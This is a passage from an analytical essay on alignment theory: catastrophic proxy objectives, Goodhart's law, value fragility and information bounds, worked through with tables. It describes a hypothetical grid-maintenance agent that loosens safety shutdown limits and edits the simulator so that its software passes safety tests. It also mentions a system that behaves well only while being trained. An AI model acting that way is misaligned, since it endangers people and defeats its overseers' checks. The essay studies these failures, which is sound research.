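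| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four, so it passes any test with β of 1/4 or more. The next table applies the Boltzmann formula to this example, starting with equal probabilities. The last column shows what the same optimising power would achieve with the correct scores.

| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Expected true value | With correct scores |
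|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Unlike the step counter, this proxy does harm from the start, because the crash begins with a quarter of the probability and has the highest score.

If going straight were worth 1.0 instead of 0.9, the agent would rank it equal to the crash, and the Boltzmann optimiser would end up crashing on half of all journeys. Like the capped step counter, the proxy would still not count as catastrophic, because some optimisers break the tie in favour of going straight. Theorem 4.2 therefore raises the threshold from 1/4 to 2/4, but a proxy that stays below it can still do a lot of damage.

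The number of settings doubles with each added switch. Twenty two-way switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, so if none is perfect, the tolerable error is just under one in a million. Someone who checks a thousand settings at random has about a one in a thousand chance of checking the one the agent has misjudged.

Concentrating probability on that setting requires much less of an increase. Suppose the agent scores one disastrous setting at 1 and no other above 0.9. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of the disaster against everything else combined are at least exp(0.1k) to 1,048,575, so k = 139 makes it more likely than not. Each further switch halves the tolerable error but adds only about 7 to the necessary k. (The number k measures how concentrated the final probabilities are, not how much computation an agent would need to achieve this.)

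The finite model is harsher than a real inspection in that it draws settings uniformly and counts all errors equally, whereas a railway engineer would check the crash first. If half the checks in the two-switch example went to the crash and the rest were spread equally over the other settings, a test with β = 1/4 would allow no error about the crash. The agent could still overrate the setting in which only train 1 turns, and the trains would then run late, at a true value of 0.4. Aiming the test this way works when people know in advance which states are worst, as they do for two trains at a junction.

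### Continuous worlds

Cross and colleagues' second model replaces the list of states with a continuous space, in which each state is a set of n numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True value and the proxy are both continuous, and each is scaled to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

Exact agreement would be too strict a requirement in such a world, so the test now allows disagreements up to a tolerance, α. Researchers draw states from a sampling distribution, and the proxy passes if the probability of a disagreement larger than α is below β. The sampling distribution can favour some regions over others, but it must have a density, so no single state has positive probability.

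Theorem 5.1 states that for every true value function, every such sampling distribution, and every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. Making the test stricter, short of requiring perfection, therefore does not rule out catastrophic proxies.

The proof turns the true value function into a catastrophic proxy by adding a thin spike:

1. Trim the extremes. Raise all values below λ to λ and lower all values above 1 − λ to 1 − λ, where λ is α/2 or 1/4, whichever is smaller. No score changes by more than α/2, so the test doesn't register this step.
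2. Choose a worst state b, where true value is 0, and draw a small ball of radius δ around it. Set the proxy to 1 at b and let it run in a straight line from there to the trimmed value at the edge of the ball.
3. Choose any other state a and build a spike in the same way, but pointing down to 0. This only satisfies the requirement that the proxy reach 0 somewhere.
4. Shrink δ until the probability of sampling a state in either ball is below β. This is always possible because the sampling distribution has a density.

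The resulting proxy is continuous, passes the test and ranks b above every other state. As optimising power grows, probability concentrates around b. True value is continuous and equals 0 at b, so expected true value approaches 0.

The first step also explains why perfect states offer no protection in a continuous world. The proxy can score every perfect state slightly too low without exceeding the tolerance, whereas in the finite model scoring a perfect state too low is an error and uses up part of β.

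A one-dimensional example shows how little warning the spike gives. Suppose true value equals x on the line from 0 to 1, sampling is uniform, α is 0.1, β is 0.01 and δ is 0.003. The upward spike is at 0 and the downward one is at 0.5. Together they cover 0.9 per cent of the line, so the proxy passes. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from the uniform distribution produces these results.

| Optimising power k | Probability of ending on the upward spike | Expected true value |
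|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.90 |
| 150 | 40% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 86% | 0.13 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.00 |

Optimising the proxy is excellent for the people concerned up to a power of about 50, and the collapse comes only at much higher power. The exact numbers depend on the invented example, but any sufficiently thin spike produces the same pattern, because it takes a lot of optimising power to concentrate much probability in a narrow region.

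Cross and colleagues write that the theorem suggests "building aligned AI systems safely is effectively impossible", but add that not all proxies are catastrophic and that theirs is not particularly natural. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that no test of this form can guarantee safety. It does not address whether training would ever produce such a spike.

They also identify an exception when there is a single worst state and the test samples only that state. A proxy must then be roughly right about that state to pass, which rules out every totally catastrophic proxy. But the proxy can still spike right next to the worst state, where true value is arbitrarily close to 0, so for every η above 0 some η-catastrophic proxy passes. Aiming the test at the worst outcome worked for the railway, but it achieves almost nothing in a continuous world because every bad state has neighbours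 that are nearly as bad.

### Being close everywhere

A different kind of accuracy does rule out catastrophe. By the bound of Buckman and colleagues, maximising a proxy that is within ε of true value in every state loses at most 2ε. In symbols, if f is true value, g the proxy, x the best state and y the state that the proxy ranks first, then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε

The loss can come close to the maximum. If two options are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and the proxy scores them 0.49 and 0.51, each score is wrong by 0.11. The agent picks the worse option and loses 0.2, just under the maximum of 0.22, which is twice the error.

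In the continuous model, unlimited optimisation loses at most ε in expected true value, because it brings the proxy's expected score to its maximum of 1 and expected true value can't be more than ε below that. If the test required agreement within α everywhere, every proxy that passed would preserve at least 1 − α of the best possible value, under any optimiser. All the harm in Theorem 5.1 comes from the exceptions that β allows, however rare they are.

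It is much harder to guarantee that a proxy agrees closely with our values in every state than in almost every state. Sampling can show that large errors are rare, but an untested region may still contain an error as large as the scale allows.

### Approximation or generalisation?

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about training AI systems on human judgements, includes the maxim that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. An approximation that is slightly wrong everywhere does little damage, but one that fits well in some region and is wildly wrong elsewhere is dangerous, because optimisation can take the world to where it fails.

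The participant who proposes the maxim thinks "bias" is a misleading word for what is wrong with human ratings, because it suggests data that are only a little off. This participant argues that in many situations ratings are very far from what people want. At a theme park, for example, queues take up 95 per cent of the time but perhaps 30 per cent of the memory. These figures are personal impressions, not measurements, but they describe a large error in an ordinary situation.

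The other participant objects with an example from their own life. At 20, they tried to maximise the number of pages they read per day, and predictably moved to lighter, faster books. They got very little of what they cared about, but easy books are not an exotic domain, so it seems odd to describe this as the metric failing to generalise.

The objection shows that the maxim combines two claims. The first is that Goodhart's law needs a large error somewhere, which the 2ε bound proves when ε is small. The page count is consistent with this, because it greatly overrates light books. The second is that the large errors occur in unfamiliar states, which doesn't follow from the bound. The reader already knew that light books existed. In Theorem 5.1, too, the sampling distribution may cover the whole world evenly, so the spike can lie in a region that the test includes but rarely samples. The maxim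 holds for both cases only if "generalisation" means going from the states where the proxy's accuracy was measured, in the proportions in which they were sampled, to the states that optimisation favours.

The same participant suggests that some situations are so unlikely that accuracy there can't matter, but adds that powerful AI systems would create situations nobody can predict. The continuous example supports this caveat. The probability of the upward spike starts at 0.3 per cent and ends at nearly 100 per cent, so a state's low probability at present is a poor reason to leave it out of the test.

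According to the dialogue, larger errors in the proxy are sometimes tolerable for states that both functions rate very low, depending on the environment and on how capable the optimiser is. In the railway example, suppose the agent scores the crash at 0.8, still a huge error for a state worth 0. Unlimited optimisation now leads to the straight route, which scores 0.9, so the error does no harm.

A weak optimiser is less safe. At k = 10, the Boltzmann formula gives the crash a probability of 24 per cent, which falls below 1 per cent only at around k = 50. The environment also matters, because the error is harmless only while the agent has an option that it scores above the crash. If repairs close the straight track for either train, the agent must choose between a crash scored at 0.8 and a delay scored at 0.7 or 0.4, so it chooses the crash.

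### What if values can't change abruptly?

The spike in the one-dimensional example rises by 0.95 over a distance of 0.003, a slope of more than 300, while true value has a slope of 1. This raises the question of whether a proxy can still be catastrophic if neither function is allowed to be so steep.

Cross and colleagues don't treat this case, and the following derivation is an elementary calculation rather than a published theorem. Suppose that moving a distance r changes true value f by at most L · r, and likewise for the proxy g. If the proxy is catastrophic, it has a top-ranked state b with g(b) = 1 and f(b) = 0. For every state at a distance r from b:

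- g is at least 1 − L · r
- f is at most L · r
- so g − f is at least 1 − 2L · r.

This difference is larger than α whenever r is less than (1 − α)/(2L). A catastrophic proxy must therefore disagree with true value by more than α at every state closer to b than that. If the probability of sampling one of these states is β or more, the proxy fails the test. When true value is x on the line from 0 to 1, L is 1 and α is 0.1, these states cover at least 45 per cent of the line. The test with β = 0.01, which the spike passed, now excludes every catastrophic proxy by a wide margin.

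The region becomes a far smaller share of the world as the number of dimensions grows. For simplicity, suppose distance is the largest change in any one of the n coordinates, so that a ball is a cube. Let L be 2 and α be 0.2, which gives a radius of 0.2. If b is in a corner of the world, the region covers 0.2ⁿ of the world's volume.

| Dimensions n | Share of the world where the proxy must disagree | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
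|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 74 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 373 |
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million | 29 million |
| 20 | 1 in 95 trillion | 290 trillion |

These shares are lower limits, but some catastrophic proxies disagree with true value over regions that are not much larger. For example, suppose true value is the average of the n coordinates, which is worst in one corner and best in the opposite one. A proxy could match this average, trimmed to slightly below 1 at the top, except for a peak at the worst corner that falls away with slope 2 and a matching dip at the best corner. This proxy is catastrophic, is never steeper than 2, and disagrees with true value by more than 0.2 only within two cubes with sides of 0.4. In twenty dimensions, these cubes occupy at most about one part in 45 million of the world, so the proxy passes any uniform test with a looser β than that. On either calculation,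 the strictness required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Less severe failures are harder to exclude. If failure only requires the proxy to lower true value to η, the same reasoning gives a radius of (1 − η − α)/(2L). For η = 0.5, with L and α as before, the radius is 0.075 instead of 0.2. In ten dimensions, this shrinks the guaranteed region from about one part in 10 million to one part in 178 billion.

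### The price of a guarantee

Mathematicians who study optimisation have reached a similar conclusion from a different problem. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) is about how many times one must evaluate an unknown function to find a point where its value is close to the maximum, and to prove that it is close, given a known limit L on the function's slope. The paper mentions nuclear engineering, where the function may measure a hazard and a safety authority may require proof of the worst case.

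Proving that a point is good can take far more evaluations of a function than finding it. If the function is constant, every point is a maximum, so one evaluation finds one. But proving that the point is within ε of the maximum takes roughly (L/ε)^d evaluations in d dimensions, where L is a known bound on the function's slope, because only a fine grid can rule out a higher peak between the points tested.

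The result applies to the proxy's error, g − f, which can have a slope of up to 2L. A perfect proxy has an error of zero everywhere, and constant functions take the most checks to certify, so researchers who had got human values exactly right would need the largest number of checks to prove it. A proxy with a large error over a wide region would be much easier to reject.

A fixed number of random samples also covers a space less closely as the number of dimensions grows. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) gives an upper bound on the distance from any point in a space to the nearest random sample. With a trillion samples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound for a three-dimensional cube is about 0.03 per cent of the cube's diameter. For a twenty-dimensional cube, it is 31 per cent of the diameter.

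The sceptical participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* imagines giving an AI system a trillion examples to teach it what happiness is. They suggest that this many examples might pin down the concept on every dimension that matters. The system might then prefer emulated humans to biological ones, which the participant would accept, but it would not replace people with unconscious imitations. According to the table above, a trillion random checks would be enough for up to sixteen dimensions.

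That count assumes the worst case, in which only the proxy's limited slope connects its scores in different states. A system that has learned a simple concept may need far fewer examples. If both functions depend on only a few features of the world, the number of dimensions may also be much smaller than the positions of atoms would suggest. But the examples have to vary along each dimension that matters. Picnics and camping trips all involve conscious people, so a trillion of them would not show whether the proxy's score depends on consciousness or only on behaviour that normally accompanies it.

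Both the derivation and the certificates also need a value for L, which nobody knows for human values. Bachoc and colleagues assume that L is known, and their results suggest that a certified method couldn't learn it while running. A small L is implausible if the world is described in physical terms. Moving a railway switch by a few centimetres can decide whether two trains collide, so true value may change very sharply with the positions of objects, even if it changes gradually with happiness or health.

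Researchers could look for the proxy's top-ranked state and judge it directly, instead of checking states at random. Every top-ranked state of a catastrophic proxy is a worst state, so one correct judgement would expose the proxy. At the junction, they would only need to ask which setting the agent prefers. In a large world, however, they would have to search as effectively as the agent they are testing, and then recognise a disaster they may never have imagined.

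## How likely is a catastrophic proxy?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of a catastrophic proxy, such as one with a thin spike at the worst state, doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. The true value function passes every test that the spiked proxy passes, and the theorems give no reason to think training is less likely to produce it. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic proxy requires a distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

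The answer depends heavily on that distribution. For the railway with 20 two-way switches and 1,048,576 settings, suppose the best setting has a value of 0.9 and the agent misjudges one setting in ten thousand, about 105 in all. If these are selected at random and each gets a random score between 0 and 1, the chance that none scores above 0.9 is about 1 in 64,000, so the agent will almost certainly prefer a setting it has misjudged. Its choice is in effect a random setting. If a single setting is worst, the agent will choose it only about once in a million cases, so catastrophic proxies in the strict sense are very rare. But if most settings cause a collision, most of these proxies will lead to one.

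If the agent instead misjudges the same settings by at most 0.05 each, the 2ε bound limits its loss to 0.1. Both agents are wrong equally often, so the difference in their losses comes from the kind of error they make.

### Does a preference for simple functions help?

Cross and colleagues consider it natural to use a simplicity prior, which makes simple functions more probable than complicated ones. They cite work by Dingle and colleagues suggesting that trained models generally favour simple functions. The usual measure of a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A typical simplicity prior halves a function's probability for each extra binary digit in that program.

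The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A **universal Turing machine** is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can, given the right program. There are infinitely many such machines, and the same function can require programs of very different lengths on different machines. Cross and colleagues point out that one can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes by choosing the machine.

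Given any universal machine and any catastrophic proxy, we can build a second machine that outputs the proxy if a program begins with 0, and otherwise removes the first digit and runs the rest on the original machine. The second machine is still universal, but the catastrophic proxy now has a one-digit program and at least half of the total probability. We can also build a third machine that outputs the true value function if a program begins with 0, and requires every other program to begin with a hundred 1s. On this machine, the catastrophic proxy has a probability below one in 10²⁹.

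Nobody would model training with either of these machines, but more ordinary machines can also give different results, and a difference of only 20 binary digits changes a probability by a factor of about a million. Cross and colleagues conclude that a result would require a stronger assumption about which machine a training process resembles.

Simple errors can also be very harmful. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short statement by Cross and colleagues' group, Dovetail Research, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of the true value function, which is essentially a one-bit change but produces the worst possible outcome. A test of agreement would normally catch the reversed function, because that function is wrong about most states. The spike would pass the test. It may not be much more complicated than the minus sign, since a short rule such as "score the worst state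 1" could be enough to add it to a program for the true value function.

The same statement describes a case in which small changes are harmless. If values resemble a smooth bowl over numerical parameters, changing the parameters slightly moves the best point only slightly. For example, suppose the comfort of a room at t degrees is 1 − (t − 20)²/100. An agent that believes the ideal is 21 degrees loses only 1 per cent of the best possible comfort.

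### Do small errors in learned values matter?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that any small difference between a proxy and human values would mean losing nearly everything of value. In the usual examples, such as Yudkowsky's minds without boredom or consciousness, someone writes down human values and forgets one. Grace expects a system that learns values from data to make less damaging mistakes. A person describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system's imperfect impression of a face would usually look very much like a face.

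Grace also questions the assumption that an AI system would take over the world suddenly, with its values fixed forever. If people can keep modifying AI systems, the result depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. She notes that companies, political processes and individuals already pursue goals that differ from broad human values, while law and social pressure restrain them. She sees the balance between such forces as an empirical question. Even if slightly wrong values became permanent, she thinks the world might still be wonderful, though not the best imaginable.

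The face analogy is weaker for an agent that optimises, because the agent looks for the highest-scoring image rather than an ordinary one. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. But this comparison assumes that people will use the system to search without constraints.

Grace's argument also relies on training to keep the learned values close to human ones. One participant in the discussion objected that training won't do this if a system has a different goal and behaves well only because it is being trained. Such a system earns the same reward whatever its goal is, so training no longer moves the goal towards human values, and the goal may be entirely unrelated to them.

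Rohin Shah agreed with Grace about learned concepts. He predicted that a system with rich enough data, including data from touch and interaction with the world, would learn roughly the same concept of a tree as humans. He did not claim to know what data would teach it human values. John Wentworth, another AI-safety researcher, replied that nobody knows how to check whether a system's idea of which things are similar matches ours. He compared the problem to designing the world's largest bridge, where a good record with smaller bridges would not satisfy an engineer.

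Shah answered that he was predicting what would happen, not guaranteeing it. This distinction explains much of the disagreement. The existence theorems rule out a guarantee, but they are hardly any evidence against the prediction that training will usually go well.

Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, argued that Grace and her critics were debating an incomplete claim. He defines fragility as a measure of sensitivity: how much the value of the final outcome changes when something at the start changes, given how the situation develops. A statement about fragility must therefore specify two things:

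- **What changes.** An error in the function that an agent maximises may have quite different effects from an error in the training of an agent that is still learning what people value.
- **What happens next.** A powerful maximiser and a milder optimiser can do very different amounts of harm with the same flawed function. Turner also suggests that recommender systems would have done less damage in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well.

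Two people may agree about how far a proxy is from human values but disagree about fragility, because one imagines a maximiser that quickly takes control and the other a gradual spread of systems that people can correct.

Wentworth would rather leave the course of events out of the definition and ask which changes to the value function are harmful under which constraints. He offered a simple model, which he admitted had many problems. Near the best state, value may fall steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. For instance, suppose value is 1 − 100a² − 0.01b², where a and b are distances from the best state. An error of 0.1 in a removes all the value, but the same error in b removes only one ten-thousandth of it. If the agent can change only b, its errors about a do no harm.

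Turner still thinks there is an argument for Yudkowsky's thesis. A world that is good by human standards uses resources in ways that are not best for most other purposes. This is a reason to expect a poor outcome from an agent whose goals have nothing to do with ours, but it leaves open how much a learned proxy has in common with human values.

In *Formalizing the fragility of values*, Dovetail Research takes a position between these views. It believes that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations that would actually end up in AI systems would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimisation, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. It gives no numbers, and "non-trivial" could describe 5 per cent or 95 per cent. It also says that much of the remaining work is purely mathematical, but mathematics alone can't determine which approximations training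 produces, as Cross and colleagues' point about Turing machines illustrates.

### A proxy with a limited number of bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, Marklund and colleagues replace the question of which proxy training will produce with the question of how much information the proxy contains about human values. Their model has four parts:

- An environment gives each policy, or complete way of behaving, a probability distribution over outcomes.
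- The true value function r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. It is random, because nobody has fully specified what the designer wants.
- The proxy r̂ contains some information about r*, but no further information about the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

The **mutual information** I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much information the proxy contains about the true value function. If the designer communicates through a message of fixed length, the proxy can't contain more information about r* than the message has bits. The message might be computer code, a written constitution or a collection of human judgements. A single choice between two given options supplies at most one bit.

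Marklund and colleagues call an expected true value catastrophic if it is below a safety threshold V†. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true value from acting without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The **primordial value** V̄, which they assume is not negative, is the best expected true value from competently maximising an objective chosen without that information. The standard deviation of true value in this second case is σ̄. The threshold V† can be any number from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀.

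They apply this to an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the grid's value under its present human managers. Even an agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, since getting a change to the software accepted takes some skill. Now suppose a highly capable agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the limits for triggering one. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, which leaves the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

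A designer who notices this particular failure can usually change the objective to prevent it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and they use their main theorem to try to measure how much the designer would have to specify.

### The information bound

Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The agent's expected true value is at least V†.
- The true value function is independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent's policies can produce.
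- The true values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so each is a separate draw from the same distribution.

It follows that

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p describes how reliably a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which any policy can produce it, and average this over the possible environments. Then p is the supremum, in effect the largest, of these averages. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, it is

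D(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The theorem implies that if the second and third assumptions hold and the proxy contains fewer bits than the bound requires, the agent's expected true value is below V†, which is catastrophic by definition.

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a special case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose each outcome has a one in L chance of being attainable. This is the same as sorting the outcomes at random into L groups and then drawing one group to be the attainable outcomes. The agent chooses the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest.

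The designer must choose the proxy without knowing which group the agent will be able to reach. A safe result is therefore likely only if the proxy's top-ranked outcome is safe in nearly every group. Without information about the true value function, each top-ranked outcome is only as likely to be safe as a random one. Raising that chance to V† requires at least D bits of information per group on average, and because the groups are independent, at least L times D bits in total.

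The general proof uses the same idea, but first replaces the proxy with the best estimate of true value derivable from it, which adds no information and can't make the agent do worse. The agent can't reach any particular outcome with an average probability above p, so its expected true value is at most the average over roughly the first 1/p outcomes in the proxy's ranking. The proxy must therefore be informative about all of these outcomes, as if the designer had listed many alternatives in case the first choices proved impossible.

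### How many bits would be enough?

Suppose one outcome in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Then V̄ is 0.000001, σ̄ is about 0.001, and V̄ + σ̄/2 is about 0.0005. If the contemporary value is 0.6, the threshold can be anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.6. Because outcomes are worth either 0 or 1, the agent's expected true value equals its chance of producing a good outcome. The theorem gives these minimum amounts of information.

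| Chance of a good outcome | Bits needed if p is one in a million | Bits needed if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 10% | 630,000 | 630 million |
| 50% | 4.5 million | 4.5 billion |

If p is one in a billion, an agent whose proxy contains fewer than 30 million bits about human values has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing a good outcome. The existence theorems do not give such a probability. However, the label "catastrophic" can make a result sound worse than it is, because the definition uses an average. If V† is 0.5, an agent that produced a perfect world 49 per cent of the time would still count as catastrophic.

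How rare good outcomes are matters much less than p. If only one outcome in a trillion were good, the last figure in the table would rise from 4.5 billion bits to about 9.5 billion, whereas making p a million times smaller would multiply the figure by a million.

Whether 4.5 billion bits is too many to obtain depends on their source. Human raters would have to make at least 4.5 billion choices between two options to supply them, far more than a team could make. But 4.5 billion bits is only about 0.56 gigabytes, and a large collection of human writing might contain that much information about what people want, although the theorem does not imply that this would be enough.

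Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger requirement for the coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The formula does not support the terabyte figure without a further assumption, because it gives the number of bits needed to pick out a good outcome, not to describe it completely. If one outcome in a million is good, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description is. The number of bits needed would approach terabytes only if almost every detail in a terabytes-long description had to be right.

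But p could also be much smaller than one in a billion. If an outcome is a complete record of everything the coding agent will observe, no agent could count on producing any particular record, so the bound would be enormous. It therefore matters whether a designer would really have to judge each record separately.

### Can the agent generalise?

The theorem's third assumption is that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Two futures that differ only in the position of one grain of sand would be as unrelated in value as a thriving city and a ruined one. No system could learn human values efficiently under this assumption, because it could not generalise from examples to new cases. Grace's argument about faces depends on this kind of generalisation.

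Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into known cells. True value is constant within a cell and independent between cells, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not beyond it. The bound has the same form, except that p now describes how reliably an agent can reach some outcome in a cell.

They argue that this may not reduce the requirement much. In their example, the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable together, so either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. The value of p is then the same for a cell as for a single outcome.

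The conclusion changes if attainability varies within a cell. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one in a million chance of being attainable. An agent then has a 63 per cent chance of being able to reach at least one outcome in a given cell. With the values in the table, the information needed for a 50 per cent chance of success falls from 4.5 million bits to about 7 bits.

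Independent attainability is as artificial as the all-or-nothing version, but there is a reason to expect something closer to it when cells are broad. Many futures contain healthy people and a reliable electricity supply, and a capable agent that couldn't bring about one of them could often bring about another. The size of the bound therefore depends mainly on the breadth of the categories that people's values follow, which the theorem does not address.

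### What else does the theorem assume?

The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist. It doesn't cover objectives that judge the agent's actions directly, as when a designer trains a system to imitate people. In the grid example, a rule against editing the simulator would also judge actions directly. Marklund and colleagues reply that the promise of superintelligence comes from rewarding results that people don't know how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer. This is a good reason to expect designers to use consequentialist objectives, but not to expect them to use only those.

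The agent must also know its environment well enough to find the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues' account of catastrophe depends on this, since they attribute the danger to competence and regard random behaviour as safe. An agent with less knowledge might do better or worse than the bound suggests. Their separate result on limited capability, Goldilocks' law, shows that such an agent can sometimes do better than the contemporary value.

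The second assumption, that true value is independent of what the agent can achieve, is doubtful in a world with safeguards. People build locks, alarms and courts to make bad outcomes harder to reach than good ones. If the agent cannot get around these safeguards, the outcomes it can reach will be better than average, and the designer may need to supply less information.

The assumption does allow the environment to favour good outcomes in another way. In the numerical example, only one outcome in a million is good, yet behaving without any information achieves 0.6. This is possible because the theorem restricts which outcomes the agent can reach, but not which behaviour leads to them. People may have arranged a good world so that ordinary or clumsy behaviour usually leaves it intact.

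But in that case the environment contains evidence of what people want. The agent in the model knows the environment but can't use this evidence, because the designer has fixed its proxy in advance. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that treats the present state of the world as a clue to human preferences.

### How much of the conclusion is already in the premises?

When the proxy contains no information about human values, catastrophe follows directly from the definitions. Optimising such a proxy can achieve at most the primordial value, which is below the threshold whenever σ̄ is above zero. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is far above it. The theorem gives no argument against doubting that arbitrary optimisation would ruin the world.

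The theorem gives the amount of information needed to avoid this result, which also depends on the premise. If p were one in a billion, raising V̄ + σ̄/2 from 0.0005 to 0.4 would reduce the information required for an expected true value of 0.5 from about 4.5 billion bits to about 29 million. If V̄ + σ̄/2 were higher than the contemporary value, no threshold would satisfy the definition.

A later paper by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), offers some support for the premise. It gives three reasons why the current world suits human preferences unusually well: people have already improved it, they continue to steer it towards states they like, and evolution has fitted their preferences to their surroundings. For example, humans did not choose the amount of oxygen in the air, but they evolved to need it. A world arranged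 without regard to human preferences would lack all three advantages.

The paper also replaces both reference points. **Baseline value** is the expected true value if nobody deploys the agent. **Orthogonal value** is the expected true value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible probability distribution. For instance, the world might be in a completely random state at every moment. The severity of a catastrophe depends on how far the agent moves true value from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers true value below the baseline, but only a tiny part of the way to the orthogonal value.

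Orthogonal value again depends on the choice of a universal machine, because "simplest" means having the shortest program. One could design a machine on which the present world is the simplest. Marklund and colleagues ask readers to imagine something like ordinary Python, and say that the distribution only has to be very simple, not the simplest. This answer is reasonable here because almost any simple description of a world that ignores human preferences would leave out food, shelter and people.

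The new definition thus makes it easier to believe that a world unrelated to human values would be close to worthless. It is harder to conclude the same about a world optimised for an actual proxy, because a proxy trained on human judgements carries some information about human values. How much that information helps depends on how well the proxy generalises, and the theorem assumes an answer to that question.

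## When does error in the proxy outgrow the value it tracks?

A proxy trained on human judgements is informative about most states and wrong about some. Statistical models of Goodhart's law describe such a proxy by writing its score as

U = V + X

where V is true value and X is the error. They usually represent optimisation as selection: draw states at random and keep only those that score at least t. Raising t makes the selection stricter. What happens to expected true value then depends on how common very large errors are, and on which states have them.

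### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how fast probability falls at extreme values. A normal distribution, which roughly fits adult height, has a light tail, meaning that the probability falls very fast. Thomas and Kwa (2023) note in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* that in such a distribution, a value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1 per cent chance of being at least five above it.

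A power law has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that X exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x from 1 upwards. A value above 4 has a 51 per cent chance of being above 5, and a value above 100 has a 97 per cent chance of being above 101.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(cx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive c. The exponential distribution, where P(X > x) = e^(−x), is just too light to qualify. Strictly speaking, a proxy with finitely many possible inputs has a highest score and can't be heavy-tailed, so the paper applies the term to any proxy that reaches very large scores and that a heavy-tailed distribution fits well.

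### Error that is independent of true value

If V and X are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected true value of a state with score t is

E[V | U = t] = t · Cov(U, V) / Var(U)

If true value and error have equal variances, the fraction is 1/2, so a score of 10 implies an expected true value of 5. If the error has four times the variance of true value, the same score implies only 2. In both cases, doubling the score doubles expected true value, so optimisation keeps helping.

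The proxy does become less useful for ranking the states that remain as selection gets stricter. When true value and error have equal variances, the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.71 across all states but only about 0.2 among the one in a million with the highest proxy scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation tends to zero, though extremely slowly.

Other error distributions give different results. In the next table, true value is uniform between 0 and 1, so its starting average is 0.5. The table compares normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to the exponential and power-law errors above.

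| Score threshold t | Expected true value, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A state with value v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so a better state can pass with a smaller error. When t is 10, a state with value 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a state with value 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the error is normally distributed, the better state is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, and this ratio grows as t rises. If the error is exponential, the better state is 2.7 times as likely to pass at any such threshold. If the error follows a power law, the better state is 1.37 times as likely to pass at t = 10 and only 1.03 times as likely at t = 100. At very high thresholds, states then pass because of large errors,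 which good and bad states are almost equally likely to have.

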